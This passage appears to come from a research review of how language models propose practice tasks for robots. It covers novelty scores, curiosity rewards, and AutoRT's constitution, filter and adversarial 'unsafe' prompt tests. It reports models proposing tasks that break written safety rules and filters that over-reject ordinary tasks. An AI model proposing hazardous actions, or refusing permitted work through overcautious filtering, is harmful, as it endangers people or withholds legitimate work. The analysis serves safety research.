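A system can also reject familiar tasks, as *OMNI-EPIC* does by checking whether each proposal is interesting. Suppose a model makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are hazardous. Suppose also that the check rejects 90% of the ordinary ones because the robot has done something similar, but only 10% of the hazardous ones because the robot has done few like them. That leaves 99 ordinary tasks and nine hazardous ones, so hazards rise from 1% of proposals to about 8% of accepted tasks.

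Ranking is stronger because the system, not the model, picks the proposal. Suppose again that one proposal in 100 is hazardous, and that a hazardous proposal always gets the highest novelty score. A system that chooses from five proposals will pick a hazardous one about 5% of the time, and one that chooses from 50 will do so 39% of the time. But if hazardous proposals score no higher than others on average, the rate stays at 1% however many proposals there are. Ranking therefore magnifies a model's rare mistakes only if those mistakes get unusually high novelty scores.

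Training the proposer itself on a reward for novelty or surprise puts the strongest pressure on its caution. This training changes the model's weights, so it could also change the model's preference for the sponge over an equally new knife. That preference should survive requests, rejections and rankings, which leave the weights unchanged. A reward with no term for danger might make a model less cautious, just as safety examples made a small model more cautious in the tests by Cui and colleagues, though their tests don't show this.

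### How RATs chooses what to practise

RATs, the system that stores successful behaviour as reusable code, ranks tasks by a score. A language model receives a list of objects, a summary of the robot's skills and a short history of recent attempts, and suggests several tasks. The system then picks the one with the highest product of two terms:

score = novelty × learnability

novelty = average of 1/√(n + 1)

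learnability = 4r(1 − r)

Here n is the number of times the robot has tried a given pairing of object and skill, and the average covers all the pairings in the task. r is the average success rate for the skills the task requires. An untried pairing with r = 0.5 scores 1, the maximum. A pairing the robot has tried 24 times, with r = 0.9, has a novelty of 0.2 and a learnability of 0.36, so it scores 0.072.

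The system uses a deliberately low estimate of r when it has little evidence. For example, the robot's main lifting skill had worked in five of 12 uses, or 42%, but the formula counted this as 19%.

Zhang and colleagues, who built RATs, print the full calculation for one turn of play in a simulated home:

| Proposed task | Novelty | r | Learnability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the top drawer closed | 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
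| Pull the partly open drawer further | 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Lift the tissue box | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Put the black cloth in the drawer | 1 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Pick up the black cloth | – | – | – | Vetoed |

The robot tried to lift the tissue box. All four scored tasks were completely new, so learnability decided the outcome. The system vetoed picking up the cloth because the simulator didn't support it.

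The score has no term for danger, and its estimate of r is based on the skill and not the object, so lifting a knife for the first time would also have scored 0.62. The model's caution could have prevented this only by keeping the knife off the list of proposals.

The full score adds a bonus for retrying some failed tasks and subtracts a penalty for tasks that resemble recent failures. Surprise affects only the retry bonus, which was zero in this example. The penalty might steer a robot away from a glass it kept dropping, but it would not discourage the robot from handling a knife close to someone's hand if it had already done so successfully.

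The learnability term usefully discourages tasks that need a skill the robot lacks. Such tasks get an r of 0.05, as putting the cloth in the drawer did, so an elaborate stunt would usually score poorly. But the term also favours skills that fail about half the time. Failing to lift a tissue box is harmless, but a robot that fails to lift a knife may drop it. RATs also retries failed tasks. Three of the ten tasks before the tissue box failed, each after four retries. One of these, lifting a videocassette, failed because the program aimed the gripper below the tabletop and caused a collision.

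### What the robot was told, and what it did

The prompt for proposing tasks tells the model to act as a child of three or four who reaches for one object and does one simple thing with it. The printed text contains no safety instruction, though the system adds details during play, such as known problems with the simulator. The model must choose objects that the robot can pick up reliably, which may prevent some breakage by accident. Another prompt gives a wine bottle as an example of an object with only about a 5% chance of success. RATs also screens its code for "unsafe patterns", but the checks that Zhang and colleagues describe are for software faults, such as endless loops.

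Most of the ten earlier tasks involved harmless things, such as a sandal, a tube of toothpaste and a walkie-talkie. But one was to lift a clothes iron, which the robot did on its first attempt. Later in the same run, it failed at tasks with a flat knife and an oven drawer. The model evidently didn't avoid every object that can hurt people. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how many such objects were within reach, so we can't tell whether the model chose them more or less often than chance.

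Choosing tasks this way did make practice more useful. The researchers compared 50 rounds of RATs play with 50 rounds of randomly sampled tasks, then tested the resulting skills on new tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tests for robot arms. The table shows average success rates for a standard robot agent given those skills and for the full RATs system.

| Practice before the test | Standard agent | Full RATs system |
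|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Random tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Tasks chosen by RATs | 32.3% | 44.3% |

For the standard agent, the advantage over random practice came mostly from tests with different objects. On tests of spatial arrangement, skills from random practice did slightly better. The comparison changes both the language model's proposals and the ranking at once, so it doesn't show how much the novelty score contributed. The researchers also didn't measure hazards, so the comparison can't show how many accidents the more useful practice would have caused.

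All the play took place in simulation, where a dropped knife can't injure anyone. The researchers then transferred the skills learned there to a physical arm that had not played, and its success rate on two tasks with cubes rose from 30.0% to 38.8%. Engineers can therefore confine the novelty-seeking stage to a simulator and still get some benefit. But a robot in simulation can practise only with the objects and physics that the simulator includes, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. This gives engineers a reason to let physical robots play as well.

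### A list that runs out

A simple calculation shows how a cautious proposer could end up choosing hazardous tasks. Suppose a kitchen offers 90 ordinary tasks and 10 hazardous ones. The robot does each task once, after which it no longer counts as new. The proposer chooses at random among the remaining tasks, but gives each hazardous task only a tenth of the weight of an ordinary one. With s ordinary tasks and h hazardous tasks left, the chance that the next task is hazardous is

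0.1h / (s + 0.1h)

This starts at 1/91, or 1.1%, and the table shows how it changes. The numbers of hazardous tasks are averages over many possible runs.

| Ordinary tasks left | Hazardous tasks left | Chance that the next task is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 45 | 9.3 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 8.1 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 13% |
| 1 | 6.7 | 40% |
| 0 | 6.1 | 100% |

The proposer is just as cautious at the end as at the beginning. It always prefers a new ordinary task to a new hazardous one by ten to one. Only the mix of remaining tasks has changed. Researchers who tested the proposer only on its first day, or only with pairs of equally new tasks, would correctly conclude that it was cautious but could still miss the later danger.

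The calculation also shows that most of the danger comes late. If the robot stopped with 45 ordinary tasks left, it would have done less than one hazardous task on average, compared with about two if it stopped with 10 left. An engineer who ended the play at that point, or put new harmless objects on the counter, would avoid the steepest rise in danger.

Real tasks stay partly new after one attempt, and in RATs they lose novelty gradually. Suppose an engineer multiplied the RATs score of every hazardous task by 0.1. An untried hazardous task with r = 0.5 would then score 0.1. An ordinary task with r = 0.9 would score 0.36 before its first attempt and just below 0.1 after its twelfth. Once every ordinary task on the list had fallen below 0.1, the system would pick the hazardous one, because it always takes the highest score. The penalty would have delayed the hazardous task by about a dozen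 attempts at each ordinary task.

### Penalties and exclusions

A soft penalty like this changes when a robot does hazardous tasks, but if the robot works through the whole list, it still does all ten. A strict exclusion gives hazardous tasks no weight, so their share stays at zero however few ordinary tasks are left. When the ordinary tasks run out, the system has to stop or repeat itself.

That guarantee depends on identifying every hazard, but even an imperfect exclusion is much safer than a penalty over a long run. Suppose a filter excludes nine of the ten hazardous tasks but treats the tenth as ordinary. The robot now has 91 tasks, and the chance of doing the missed one on any given turn is 1 in 91, the same 1.1% at which the soft penalty began. Here, though, the chance doesn't grow as the list shrinks, and the robot does one hazardous task in total instead of ten.

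An overcautious filter loses part of this advantage, and current models are often overcautious. If a filter rejected half of the 90 ordinary tasks and still missed one hazard, that hazard would be one of the 46 remaining tasks, and its chance of being picked on any turn would double to 2.2%.

A demand for novelty may also make the filter's job harder. A filter that recognises the danger of a knife near a hand might miss the danger in a more unusual task, such as drying a wet sponge on a toaster. A system that keeps looking for unusual proposals will send the filter more of the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Filter errors of this kind occurred in AutoRT, whose designers wanted diverse tasks.

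Excluding hazardous tasks from a system like RATs should be fairly easy, because the system already rejects tasks that the simulator can't run and could reject hazardous ones at the same point. The check would probably add little processing. In a ten-round sample, proposing tasks accounted for only 1.9% of the text that the language models processed, while diagnosing failures accounted for 40.5%. Checking a handful of proposals per round for safety might take about as much processing as writing them.

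Deciding what to exclude is harder, because a filter that ruled out every task with a credible chance of injury would stop the robot from practising a lot of ordinary housework.

### Whether safe tasks run out

The obvious objection is that a kitchen has far more than 90 harmless tasks. A dozen harmless objects form 132 ordered pairs, and putting the first object beside, on top of or inside the second gives 396 arrangements. Some of these are impossible, but tasks with three objects add many more, and so does each new object.

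The limited evidence from actual runs mostly supports the objection. In RATs, all the scored proposals in round 15 were still completely new, and so was the task in round 25, sliding a shoe. The proposals saved from the 50 rounds covered more than 30 kinds of object. The island agent that drew a figure in 25 sessions started each hour with only twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and it was still drawing when its thirty hours ended. Neither system had turned to hazards for lack of other ideas.

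These runs were short, though, and RATs had a varied supply of simulated furniture and objects. A robot that tried 50 tasks a day at one counter would get through 396 arrangements in about eight days.

How long the supply of harmless new tasks lasts also depends on how the archive compares tasks. If every distinct description counts as new, the robot can keep sliding the mug to slightly different places forever. Interestingness judgments are meant to prevent this, so the robot will run out of harmless tasks sooner with a model that detects repetition well than with a simple count of descriptions. The model might also reject a new hazardous task as a variation on an old one, but only if the robot had already done something similar.

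Exhaustion is most likely when a robot works for a long time in one place, with a strict check for repetition and no new objects. A robot that moves between rooms or plays for a few hours may never face it. Ranking is a more immediate concern for such a robot, because RATs would have given an untried knife the same score as an untried tissue box on the robot's first day.

### Training a model on its own surprise

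Ranking can select only from what a model suggests, but training can change the suggestions. *What You Think Is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this with GLANCE, a method that trains a vision-language model partly on its own prediction errors. GLANCE rewards the model's actions rather than task proposals, so it is evidence of what such a reward can do to a model, but only indirect evidence about task proposers.

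At each turn, the model looks at an image, describes it, reasons about what to do, predicts in words what will happen, and acts. One example of a prediction is that a purple cube will be stacked on a green one. A small network converts the model's internal representation of that prediction into a list of visual features. Another network extracts the same kind of features from the next image. The curiosity reward is

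r = β‖p − y‖²

where p is the list of predicted features, y is the list from the actual image, and β sets how much curiosity counts. The method first rescales both lists to a length of 1. If the cube falls off, the prediction doesn't match the image and the reward is higher. The algorithm then adjusts the whole model to earn more of this reward along with its reward for completing tasks.

This novelty is measured by prediction error, so rewarding it could lead to hazards in the ways described earlier. A language model has learned from text that dropped glasses break, so it can predict this before dropping one, and its prediction error should be smaller than that of a learner that starts with no knowledge. But it can't predict where each shard will land, and the reward depends on how the scene looks, so breaking a glass might still be rewarded.

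GLANCE also keeps surprise from fading permanently. Li and colleagues found that the small network soon learned to match predictions to images, after which the reward shrank and the model stopped exploring. They therefore reset that network to random values whenever the error stopped changing, which made familiar scenes surprising again. On a physical robot, these resets could reduce the pressure to find new hazards by making the sponge rewarding again, but they could also restore the reward for a hazard the robot had already learned to predict.

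Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on puzzles, simulated navigation, a simulated robot arm and a drawing task. With one training method, the arm completed 25% of its tasks without the curiosity reward and 66% with it. They attribute the improvement to the reward for trying unfamiliar interactions between the hand and the objects. They recorded success but not collisions, force or dropped objects, so it isn't clear whether the arm also handled things more roughly.

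The closest thing to a hazard in their tests is a puzzle called FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid with holes. Adding curiosity raised the success rate from 72% to 78% with the most detailed task rewards, and from 71% to 73% with sparser ones. If surprise had strongly attracted the model to the holes, success would probably have fallen. But a player can fail by running out of turns as well as by falling in, and the researchers don't report how often the model fell. The prompt also told the model to avoid the holes, which are easy to predict once the player has seen them.

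The model did best when β, which sets the strength of the curiosity reward, was between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.5, according to Li and colleagues, the reward "distracts the agent" and exploration becomes noisy. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a reward for surprise can override what a model would otherwise do. However, it overrode progress on the task, and nobody has shown that it would override caution as easily.

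### Learnability is not surprise

Some systems train the proposer directly, but with a different reward. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model proposes and solves reasoning problems, without any written by people. An environment checks each proposal and turns it into a problem with a known answer. The model earns one reward for solving problems and another for proposing ones that are challenging but learnable.

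In a kitchen, a proposer trained on surprise might favour making messes, while one trained on learnability might favour difficult feats, including some with sharp objects. Every glass pushed off a counter breaks in an unpredictable way, but the push always succeeds, so a measure like the one in RATs would give it no learnability. The same measure would give the maximum score to catching a tossed knife if the robot succeeded half the time.

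| System | What it rewards or scores | What the score affects | Evidence about hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATs | Rarely tried pairings of object and skill, with skills that succeed about half the time | Which proposal the robot attempts | None measured, though play included an iron and a knife |
| GLANCE | The gap between a written prediction and the next image | How the model acts | None measured, though one puzzle had holes |
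| *Absolute Zero* | Problems that are challenging but learnable | Which problems the model proposes | None for robots, since its tasks are reasoning problems |

No published study appears to have trained a robot's task proposer on novelty or surprise and counted the hazards it proposed before and after. Researchers could do this without moving a robot, by training copies of one model with different values of β and giving every copy the same kitchen images and task archives. People who didn't know which copy had written each proposal would then mark the hazardous ones. If the trained copies chose more hazards among equally new tasks, the reward would have weakened the model's caution. If they chose more only when the archive already held most of the harmless tasks, the cause would be the shortage of new harmless tasks.

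## What happened when a language model proposed tasks to real robots

The AutoRT project counted the unsuitable tasks that its language model proposed to real robots, although it didn't train the model to seek novelty. Ahn and colleagues labelled about 400 proposals, some made in ordinary rooms and others in rooms they had stocked with things the robots weren't supposed to touch.

The models are old by the standards of this field. Ahn and colleagues used two vision-language models, PaLI and FlexCap, to describe scenes, but they don't name the language model that wrote the tasks. Google DeepMind announced the project in *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* in January 2024, so all three models must be older than that.

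### Seven months in four office buildings

Each robot had one arm on a wheeled base and a camera on its head. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different tasks in offices, kitchens and cafeterias. At the busiest times, more than 20 ran at once.

A robot drove to a spot near some objects, and a vision-language model described the scene and listed five objects in it, for example soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge. The language model received only this text, so it had no information about a knife if the description left one out.

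The system had three ways to move the arm. A simple program could pick things up, a learned policy called RT-2 could also do things like open drawers, and a person could control the arm remotely. The system chose one of these first, then used that method's prompt to get tasks from the language model.

| What moved the arm | Attempts | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 73,293 | Three tasks, each consisting of "pick" and an object |
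| Person with remote control | 3,060 | Ten tasks with "complex, creative, precise and dexterous motions" |
| RT-2 | 936 | Ten tasks of set types, such as picking, opening or knocking down an object |

In about 95% of the attempts, the language model decided only which object the robot should pick up. It could freely invent tasks in the 4% that a person carried out. The 77,000 attempts are therefore much weaker evidence about open-ended proposals than you would expect from so many.

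### The rules in the prompt

The robot constitution was part of every standard prompt. It starts with three rules adapted from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which tell the robot, in order of priority, not to injure people, to protect itself, and to obey orders. Asimov ranked obedience above self-protection, but Ahn and colleagues swapped the two because they thought people were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people. They also dropped Asimov's ban on letting people come to harm through inaction, since they didn't want to bias the robots toward doing nothing.

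The next three rules cover safety and bar the robot from attempting tasks that involve people, animals or other living things, and from interacting with sharp or electrical objects. Two more rules, about the robot's body, rule out objects heavier than a book and tasks that need two arms.

At the kitchen counter, these rules would forbid the knife and an electric kettle but allow the sponge, the mug and, apparently, a wine glass. Ahn and colleagues say the rules discourage robots from handling fragile things, but the printed rules don't mention fragility, and the prompt for RT-2 lists knocking things down as an acceptable kind of task.

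The affordance filter received the same constitution, a summary of what each control method could do, and 14 worked examples. For each proposed task, it had to name a suitable control method or give a reason for rejection. One example rejects "pick person" under the rule against harming people. Another approves putting beans into a coffee grinder, which arguably breaks the rule about electrical objects. After filtering, the system chose at random among the accepted tasks.

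Ahn and colleagues supplemented the models with human supervision and physical safeguards. One person typically watched three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones, and had to keep them in sight unless the area was barricaded. The robots stopped if the force on their joints passed a limit, and each had an emergency stop button. People also removed unsafe objects from the rooms during normal operation. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, the system "safely orchestrated" the robots, but neither the announcement nor the paper gives figures for injuries, damage or emergency stops.

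### How much novelty AutoRT demanded

AutoRT put fairly little pressure on the language model to propose novel tasks. The prompt for remote control asked for creative tasks and ruled out "boring pick and place", but none of the printed prompts includes a list of past tasks. The system scored each attempt by how much its images differed from earlier ones, but only afterwards, and it didn't use the scores to rank proposals. AutoRT therefore can't test whether a robot will turn to hazards once its archive is full of harmless tasks.

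It is also unclear whether the robots tended to drive toward unfamiliar objects. The main text describes choosing places in proportion to their distance from an average of objects already seen, which would favour unfamiliar ones. But the formula in the appendix gives higher scores to places that resemble an average of familiar objects, such as apples, sponges and mugs. According to the appendix, this steers robots toward easier tasks. If the robots used the formula as printed, they tended to drive toward familiar objects.

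People supplied much of the variety. They gathered more than 100 objects, such as plastic toys and soda cans, scattered some of them around the rooms and changed them every day.

In a small trial, a robot announced its diversity score after each attempt, and its supervisor rearranged the scene to try to raise the score. The rooms ended up with crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects on top of chairs. Ahn and colleagues didn't measure hazards in these rooms, but an object on a chair is probably easier to knock down than one in the middle of a table. People trying to raise a diversity score may make a room more precarious even if the language model stays the same.

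### Proposals in ordinary rooms

Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks that the language model proposed for 64 scenes. They judged 228 (88%) acceptable. After the filter, 214 tasks remained, of which 200 (93%) were acceptable.

The filter removed 45 tasks, 17 of them unsuitable and 28 acceptable. It removed 55% of the 31 unsuitable tasks and about one in eight of the acceptable ones. The share of unsuitable tasks fell from 12% to 6.5%.

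A task had to be both safe and feasible to count as acceptable, so these rates don't measure hazard alone. Asking a one-armed robot to peel a banana would count as unsuitable, and so would asking it to pick up a knife. The 31 unsuitable tasks could have been mostly dangerous or mostly impossible. At most 12% of the proposals were unsafe by the researchers' standards, when the prompt included the constitution and people removed unsafe objects from the rooms.

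All 14 tasks that the filter missed came from the remote-control prompt. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to forcing those proposals to be highly diverse. They may be right, but a person with a remote control can also do far more than a program that only picks things up, so there were fewer grounds for the filter to reject those tasks. They don't report how many of the 259 proposals, or of the 31 unsuitable ones, came from each prompt. If all 31 came from the remote-control prompt, all 14 misses had to come from it too.

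The people controlling the arms rejected the 14 tasks. It was sensible to have a person check every task from the prompt that allowed the most invention, but as a result nobody saw what would have happened if the robots had attempted those 14 on their own.

Another test shows more clearly what the language model proposed before filtering. When the researchers asked how it would clean up a mess, it suggested unplugging a cable from the electronics on a desk, which seems to break the written rule about electrical objects. When they asked for gardening tasks, it suggested a precaution nobody had requested, which was to move a bottle away from a plant so that it wouldn't fall and damage the plant.

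### Rooms with forbidden objects

For a harder test, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including sharp objects, people and lifelike toy animals. They compared three prompts for proposing tasks.

In the "unsafe" prompt, the researchers told the language model that its robot was dismantling an office, gave examples such as "pick pen and poke person" and "break window", and asked for similar tasks. The "minimal" prompt was the standard one for remote control without the constitution, so it still included the request for complex and creative tasks. The "constitutional" prompt included the constitution's rules. The researchers then filtered the proposals with the constitution, filtered them without it, or left them unfiltered.

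| Prompt for proposing | Filter | Tasks kept | Safe tasks kept | Share safe | Unsafe tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | None | 49 | 13 | 27% | – |
| Unsafe | Minimal | 43 | 11 | 26% | 4 of 36 |
| Unsafe | Constitutional | 15 | 13 | 87% | 34 of 36 |
| Minimal | None | 50 | 9 | 18% | – |
| Minimal | Minimal | 34 | 5 | 15% | 12 of 41 |
| Minimal | Constitutional | 14 | 8 | 57% | 35 of 41 |
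| Constitutional | None | 50 | 35 | 70% | – |
| Constitutional | Minimal | 39 | 26 | 67% | 2 of 15 |
| Constitutional | Constitutional | 30 | 25 | 83% | 10 of 15 |

"Safe" again means both safe and feasible. The last cell corrects what looks like a copying error in the paper, which gives 26 of 39. The constitutional prompt produced only 15 unsafe tasks, and five of the 30 tasks the filter kept were unsafe, so it must have caught the other ten. Both 10 of 15 and 26 of 39 round to 67%, and 26 of 39 is also the share of safe tasks in the row above.

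The minimal prompt produced a smaller share of safe tasks (9 of 50) than the prompt that asked for unsafe ones (13 of 49), but the difference is too small to support a conclusion. If both prompts produced safe tasks at the same rate, chance would create a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. The true share of safe tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points higher under the minimal prompt to 25 points higher under the unsafe one. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the proposals as independent when they all came from the same five scenes.

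The effect of the rules is much clearer. Adding the constitution to the minimal prompt raised the share of safe tasks from 18% to 70%, a difference far too large to explain in the same way. On the project's website, Ahn and colleagues compare 18% with 83%, but the higher figure also includes the effect of the filter. Most of that improvement came from giving the model the rules before it proposed any tasks.

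### Safe share and number of safe tasks

The highest share of safe tasks, 87%, came from combining the unsafe prompt with the constitutional filter. Using the constitution in both the prompt and the filter gave 83%, a difference well within what chance could produce. The wording of the prompt still matters when the filter is good, because the constitutional prompt left 25 safe tasks out of 50 proposals and the unsafe prompt left 13 out of 49, so the robot would have about twice as many safe tasks to practise with the constitutional prompt.

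The minimal prompt did worse on both counts, with eight safe tasks and six unsafe ones left after the constitutional filter. A robot choosing among these at random would pick an unsafe task 43% of the time, compared with 17% when both steps used the constitution.

Even a 17% rate would be alarming for a robot working alone, because in rooms like these it would pick an unsafe or infeasible task about once in every six turns. Ahn and colleagues conclude that some human supervision is necessary because prompting a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow the instructions.

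The filter also seems to have had more trouble with subtler cases. It caught 94% of the unsuitable tasks from the unsafe prompt, but only 67% of those from the constitutional prompt. When a model has already tried to follow the rules, the unsuitable tasks it still proposes are probably the hardest to classify, and a second model with the same rules may make the same mistakes. The numbers are small, so this only hints that two checks with the same constitution provide less protection than two independent ones.

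Without the constitution, the filter was nearly useless for safety. It removed nine of the 35 safe tasks generated with the constitutional prompt but only two of the 15 unsafe ones. Its worked examples still mentioned the rules, including the one against harming people, but its main instruction was to decide whether the robot could do each task.

### What counted as unsafe

The paper lists ten tasks that the unsafe prompt produced for a scene with scissors and a fire extinguisher. They include cutting a piece of paper, opening a package with the scissors, and moving the extinguisher to a safety cabinet. None involves attacking anyone, although the prompt suggested poking a person with a pen.

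This fits the idea of a human safety prior, since the model responded to a request for destructive tasks with mostly ordinary office work. But the sample covers only one scene, and the listed tasks mention no people. There may have been no one in the scene, so the lack of proposals to hurt someone is weak evidence.

The constitutional filter rejected nine of the ten tasks because they involved something sharp or heavy. It even rejected moving the extinguisher to the safety cabinet. The minimal filter rejected only a proposal to lift the table.

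Many of the "unsafe" tasks in the experiment may therefore have been things that office workers do every day. A model whose prompt doesn't include the constitution isn't told that the researchers have banned scissors, so the 18% figure partly measures how well the model predicts their rules. However, a cautious proposer should account for the chance that a robot with a simple gripper will handle scissors badly. Newer models had similar trouble keeping to the limits of particular grippers.

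Written rules can be too broad and still leave gaps. A ban on sharp objects stops a robot from putting a knife safely away, and AutoRT's printed rules don't mention hot water or glass. Sermanet and colleagues argue that AutoRT's constitution, a list written by hand, can't cover the many rare situations that might be unsafe. They had models generate rules from examples of undesirable situations and then revise the rules automatically. For one generated constitution, revision raised agreement with people's judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%.

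### How far AutoRT answers the question

AutoRT is good evidence that an early language model, unaided, was not cautious enough to keep robots away from forbidden objects. It isn't evidence that the model favored dangerous objects, because AutoRT doesn't report how many permitted objects each scene contained. If most of the objects in front of the robot were forbidden, a proposer choosing at random would usually have picked one too.

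Ahn and colleagues compared the feasibility of the language model's tasks with that of tasks from a random proposer, which paired a verb from a list with an object in the scene. Without a particular theme, 83% of the language model's tasks were feasible, compared with 52% of the random proposer's. They didn't run the random proposer in the rooms with forbidden objects, so we don't know whether the language model chose those objects more or less often than chance.

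The experiment also can't show whether asking for creativity caused some of the unsafe proposals, because the minimal and constitutional prompts both asked for complex, creative tasks. Comparing them shows that rules help when that request stays the same. A prompt asking for simple, useful tasks in the same five rooms would have tested the effect of the request itself. The 14 misses in ordinary rooms suggest that it might have contributed, but they come from prompts that differed in several other ways.

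Most importantly, AutoRT had no robot rewarded for prediction errors. Such a robot might have touched the scissors more often than the language model proposed using them, or it might have spent its time watching a curtain move. Comparing its choices with the 93% figure would be unfair, because that figure reflects a constitution, a filter and rooms that people had partly cleared of dangerous objects. A fair comparison would give both proposers the same protections. Engineers can't put written rules into a prediction-error reward, but they can remove knives or stop the arm from reaching them.

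### Later robots chose from shorter lists

Several later systems have given language models less freedom than AutoRT did. In Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, five robot arms collected over 30,000 attempts in a few weeks. The researchers found that their vision-language model, CogVLM, might suggest opening a microwave door that the arm couldn't reach. They therefore wrote a list of tasks that the robot could physically do, and CogVLM decided only which of them were possible in the current scene. The system then chose the task with the highest value of

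√(log(N + 1) / (n + 1))

where n is the number of attempts at that task and N is the number of attempts at all the tasks that are currently possible. N is the same for every task, so the formula always picks the one the robot has tried least.

This is a strong form of novelty pressure, but it can't lead to a hazardous task unless a person has put one on the list. The list works like the strict exclusion in the earlier kitchen calculation, although the researchers adopted it because of what the robot could do, not for safety. The robots' success rates still roughly doubled across ten scenes. The robots worked behind plexiglass barriers, which kept objects from falling off the tables overnight.

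Two systems from 2026 also use fixed lists, but they don't simply choose the least-tried task. The robot in Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, favours tasks with few successes so far. A vision-language model works out which steps would make the chosen task possible, such as putting a pineapple on a shelf so that the robot can practise taking it down. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, have the robot favour whatever it currently does badly. The weight of each task is

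w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts and ε is a small minimum that keeps mastered tasks in rotation. A task with a 20% success rate gets four times the weight of one with an 80% success rate. That is harmless when the robot is putting a cube into a bowl. If the list included knives, the robot would spend the most time on the knife tasks it was most likely to fail.

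Both groups report how often people had to step in. Liang and colleagues intervened five times in 26 hours, or in 0.26% of attempts, which took about a minute in total. Fang and colleagues had to restore the scene 30 times in a six-hour run of 456 attempts, or about once every 15 attempts. These figures measure how well the robots work without help, so they are a poor substitute for a count of hazards. They would include retrieving a lost cube but might miss a blade passing close to someone's hand.

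In *RADAR* (2026), a vision-language model proposes each task together with its reverse, such as picking up a cup and putting it down, so that the robot can restore the scene without human help. This requirement could also discourage some damage, because a robot can't unbreak a glass. It would do less to prevent injuries, since a robot can pick up a knife and put it back down even if it cuts someone in the process.

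Google DeepMind has continued to study how well models judge danger. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) uses the ASIMOV questions to measure safety. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, including reasoning about safety before acting, collision avoidance and automated searches for weaknesses. Scores on questions like ASIMOV's are a better guide to how well a model would filter tasks than to which tasks it would propose.

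### A reason to avoid uncertainty

Yin and colleagues let a vision-language model propose tasks more freely than these list-based systems do. In their printed prompt, they ask the robot to "randomly manipulate/arrange objects" on a table and encourage different verbs and nouns, but they don't mention sharp objects, people or breakage. The main test objects were a bowl, a carrot, a toy polar bear, blocks and a towel, so there was little for the robot to break and nothing obviously sharp. The robot's 30 hours of play therefore provide almost no evidence of what the model would have proposed with a knife on the table.

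Their paper is more useful for explaining why they chose a language model. They considered having the robot seek out whatever its video model was most uncertain about, which is close to the older kind of curiosity. They call this appealing in theory but found it hard to make reliable. The video model would need frequent updates as new data arrived, and the reward could drift in ways that "complicate monitoring and safety". Asking a language model for varied tasks avoided this problem.

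Engineers with a physical robot therefore considered both kinds of proposer and rejected the uncertainty-seeking one partly for safety. That favours the language model, but it is a judgment about how easy each system would be to run, and they don't report testing both kinds with the same objects in reach. Their concern is also about a reward that keeps changing, rather than one that favours broken glass. They still suggest that future systems could prioritise interactions that are rare in the data or that the model is uncertain about, because their robot often repeated itself.

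## Whether the danger comes from the task or from how it is carried out

A language model that proposes only harmless tasks can still lead to accidents. If it suggests putting a mug on a shelf, the robot arm could swing the mug into someone's face or knock over a kettle on the way. AutoRT's counts of safe and unsafe proposals can't include such accidents, because the proposals are counted before the robot moves. To compare the physical safety of two task proposers, we also need to know how well the robot carries out the tasks each one suggests.

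### Adding up the risk

The chance that a proposal ends in harm is

risk = Σ P(proposed) × P(accepted) × P(harm)

where Σ adds up the products for all the tasks the robot might attempt. P(proposed) is the chance that the proposer suggests a task, P(accepted) is the chance that the task gets past any filter, and P(harm) is the chance that this particular robot injures someone or damages something when it attempts the task. Dividing the total by the share of proposals that the filter accepts gives the risk per attempt.

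A cautious language model lowers P(proposed) for hazardous tasks. A filter like AutoRT's lowers P(accepted). Neither changes how steadily the gripper holds a mug.

In this invented example, a hazardous task causes harm in 20% of attempts.

| Situation | Hazardous share of attempts | Harm per ordinary attempt | Risk per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious proposer | 10% | 0.5% | 2.45% |
| More cautious proposer | 2% | 0.5% | 0.89% |
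| More cautious proposer, exploratory movements | 2% | 2% | 2.36% |

The first total is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.005. Switching to the more cautious proposer removes almost two thirds of the risk. If the robot then tries unfamiliar movements that make ordinary tasks four times as dangerous, nearly all of that benefit disappears, even though the proposals are the same. The last row probably understates the risk, since exploratory movements would probably make the hazardous tasks more dangerous too.

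Ordinary tasks cause 18% of the risk with the less cautious proposer and 55% with the more cautious one. As a proposer gets better at avoiding hazards, the remaining risk depends more on how the robot moves.

The three chances can also affect one another. The robot has often had little practice at tasks that are new to the archive, so P(harm) may rise with novelty whichever kind of proposer chose the task.

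### How a harmless task goes wrong

How well AutoRT's robots carried out tasks varied widely with the method of control. People controlling the arms remotely succeeded in 82% of attempts, the simple picking program in 21%, and the learned policy RT-2 in 4.7%. Ahn and colleagues attribute RT-2's low rate to rooms and objects that differed from its training data. The three methods didn't attempt the same tasks, so these figures don't rank them fairly.

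Failure rates don't measure how often accidents happen. The picking program failed about 58,000 times, but a failed attempt to pick up a sponge usually leaves the sponge on the counter. A robot can also create danger while succeeding at its task, for example when it carries a knife past someone's hand to the rack.

Some accidents begin with a mistake about what is in the scene. Ahn and colleagues warn that a vision-language model may invent objects or misread a blurred image, and that later steps build on the error. In one worked example, their filter rejects a request to pick up a shadow. Reaching for a shadow is harmless, but a model that overlooks a wine glass behind a mug could send the arm into it. In another example, the filter accepts pouring a kettle into a plant, with a person controlling the arm. A text description of the scene might not mention whether the water is hot.

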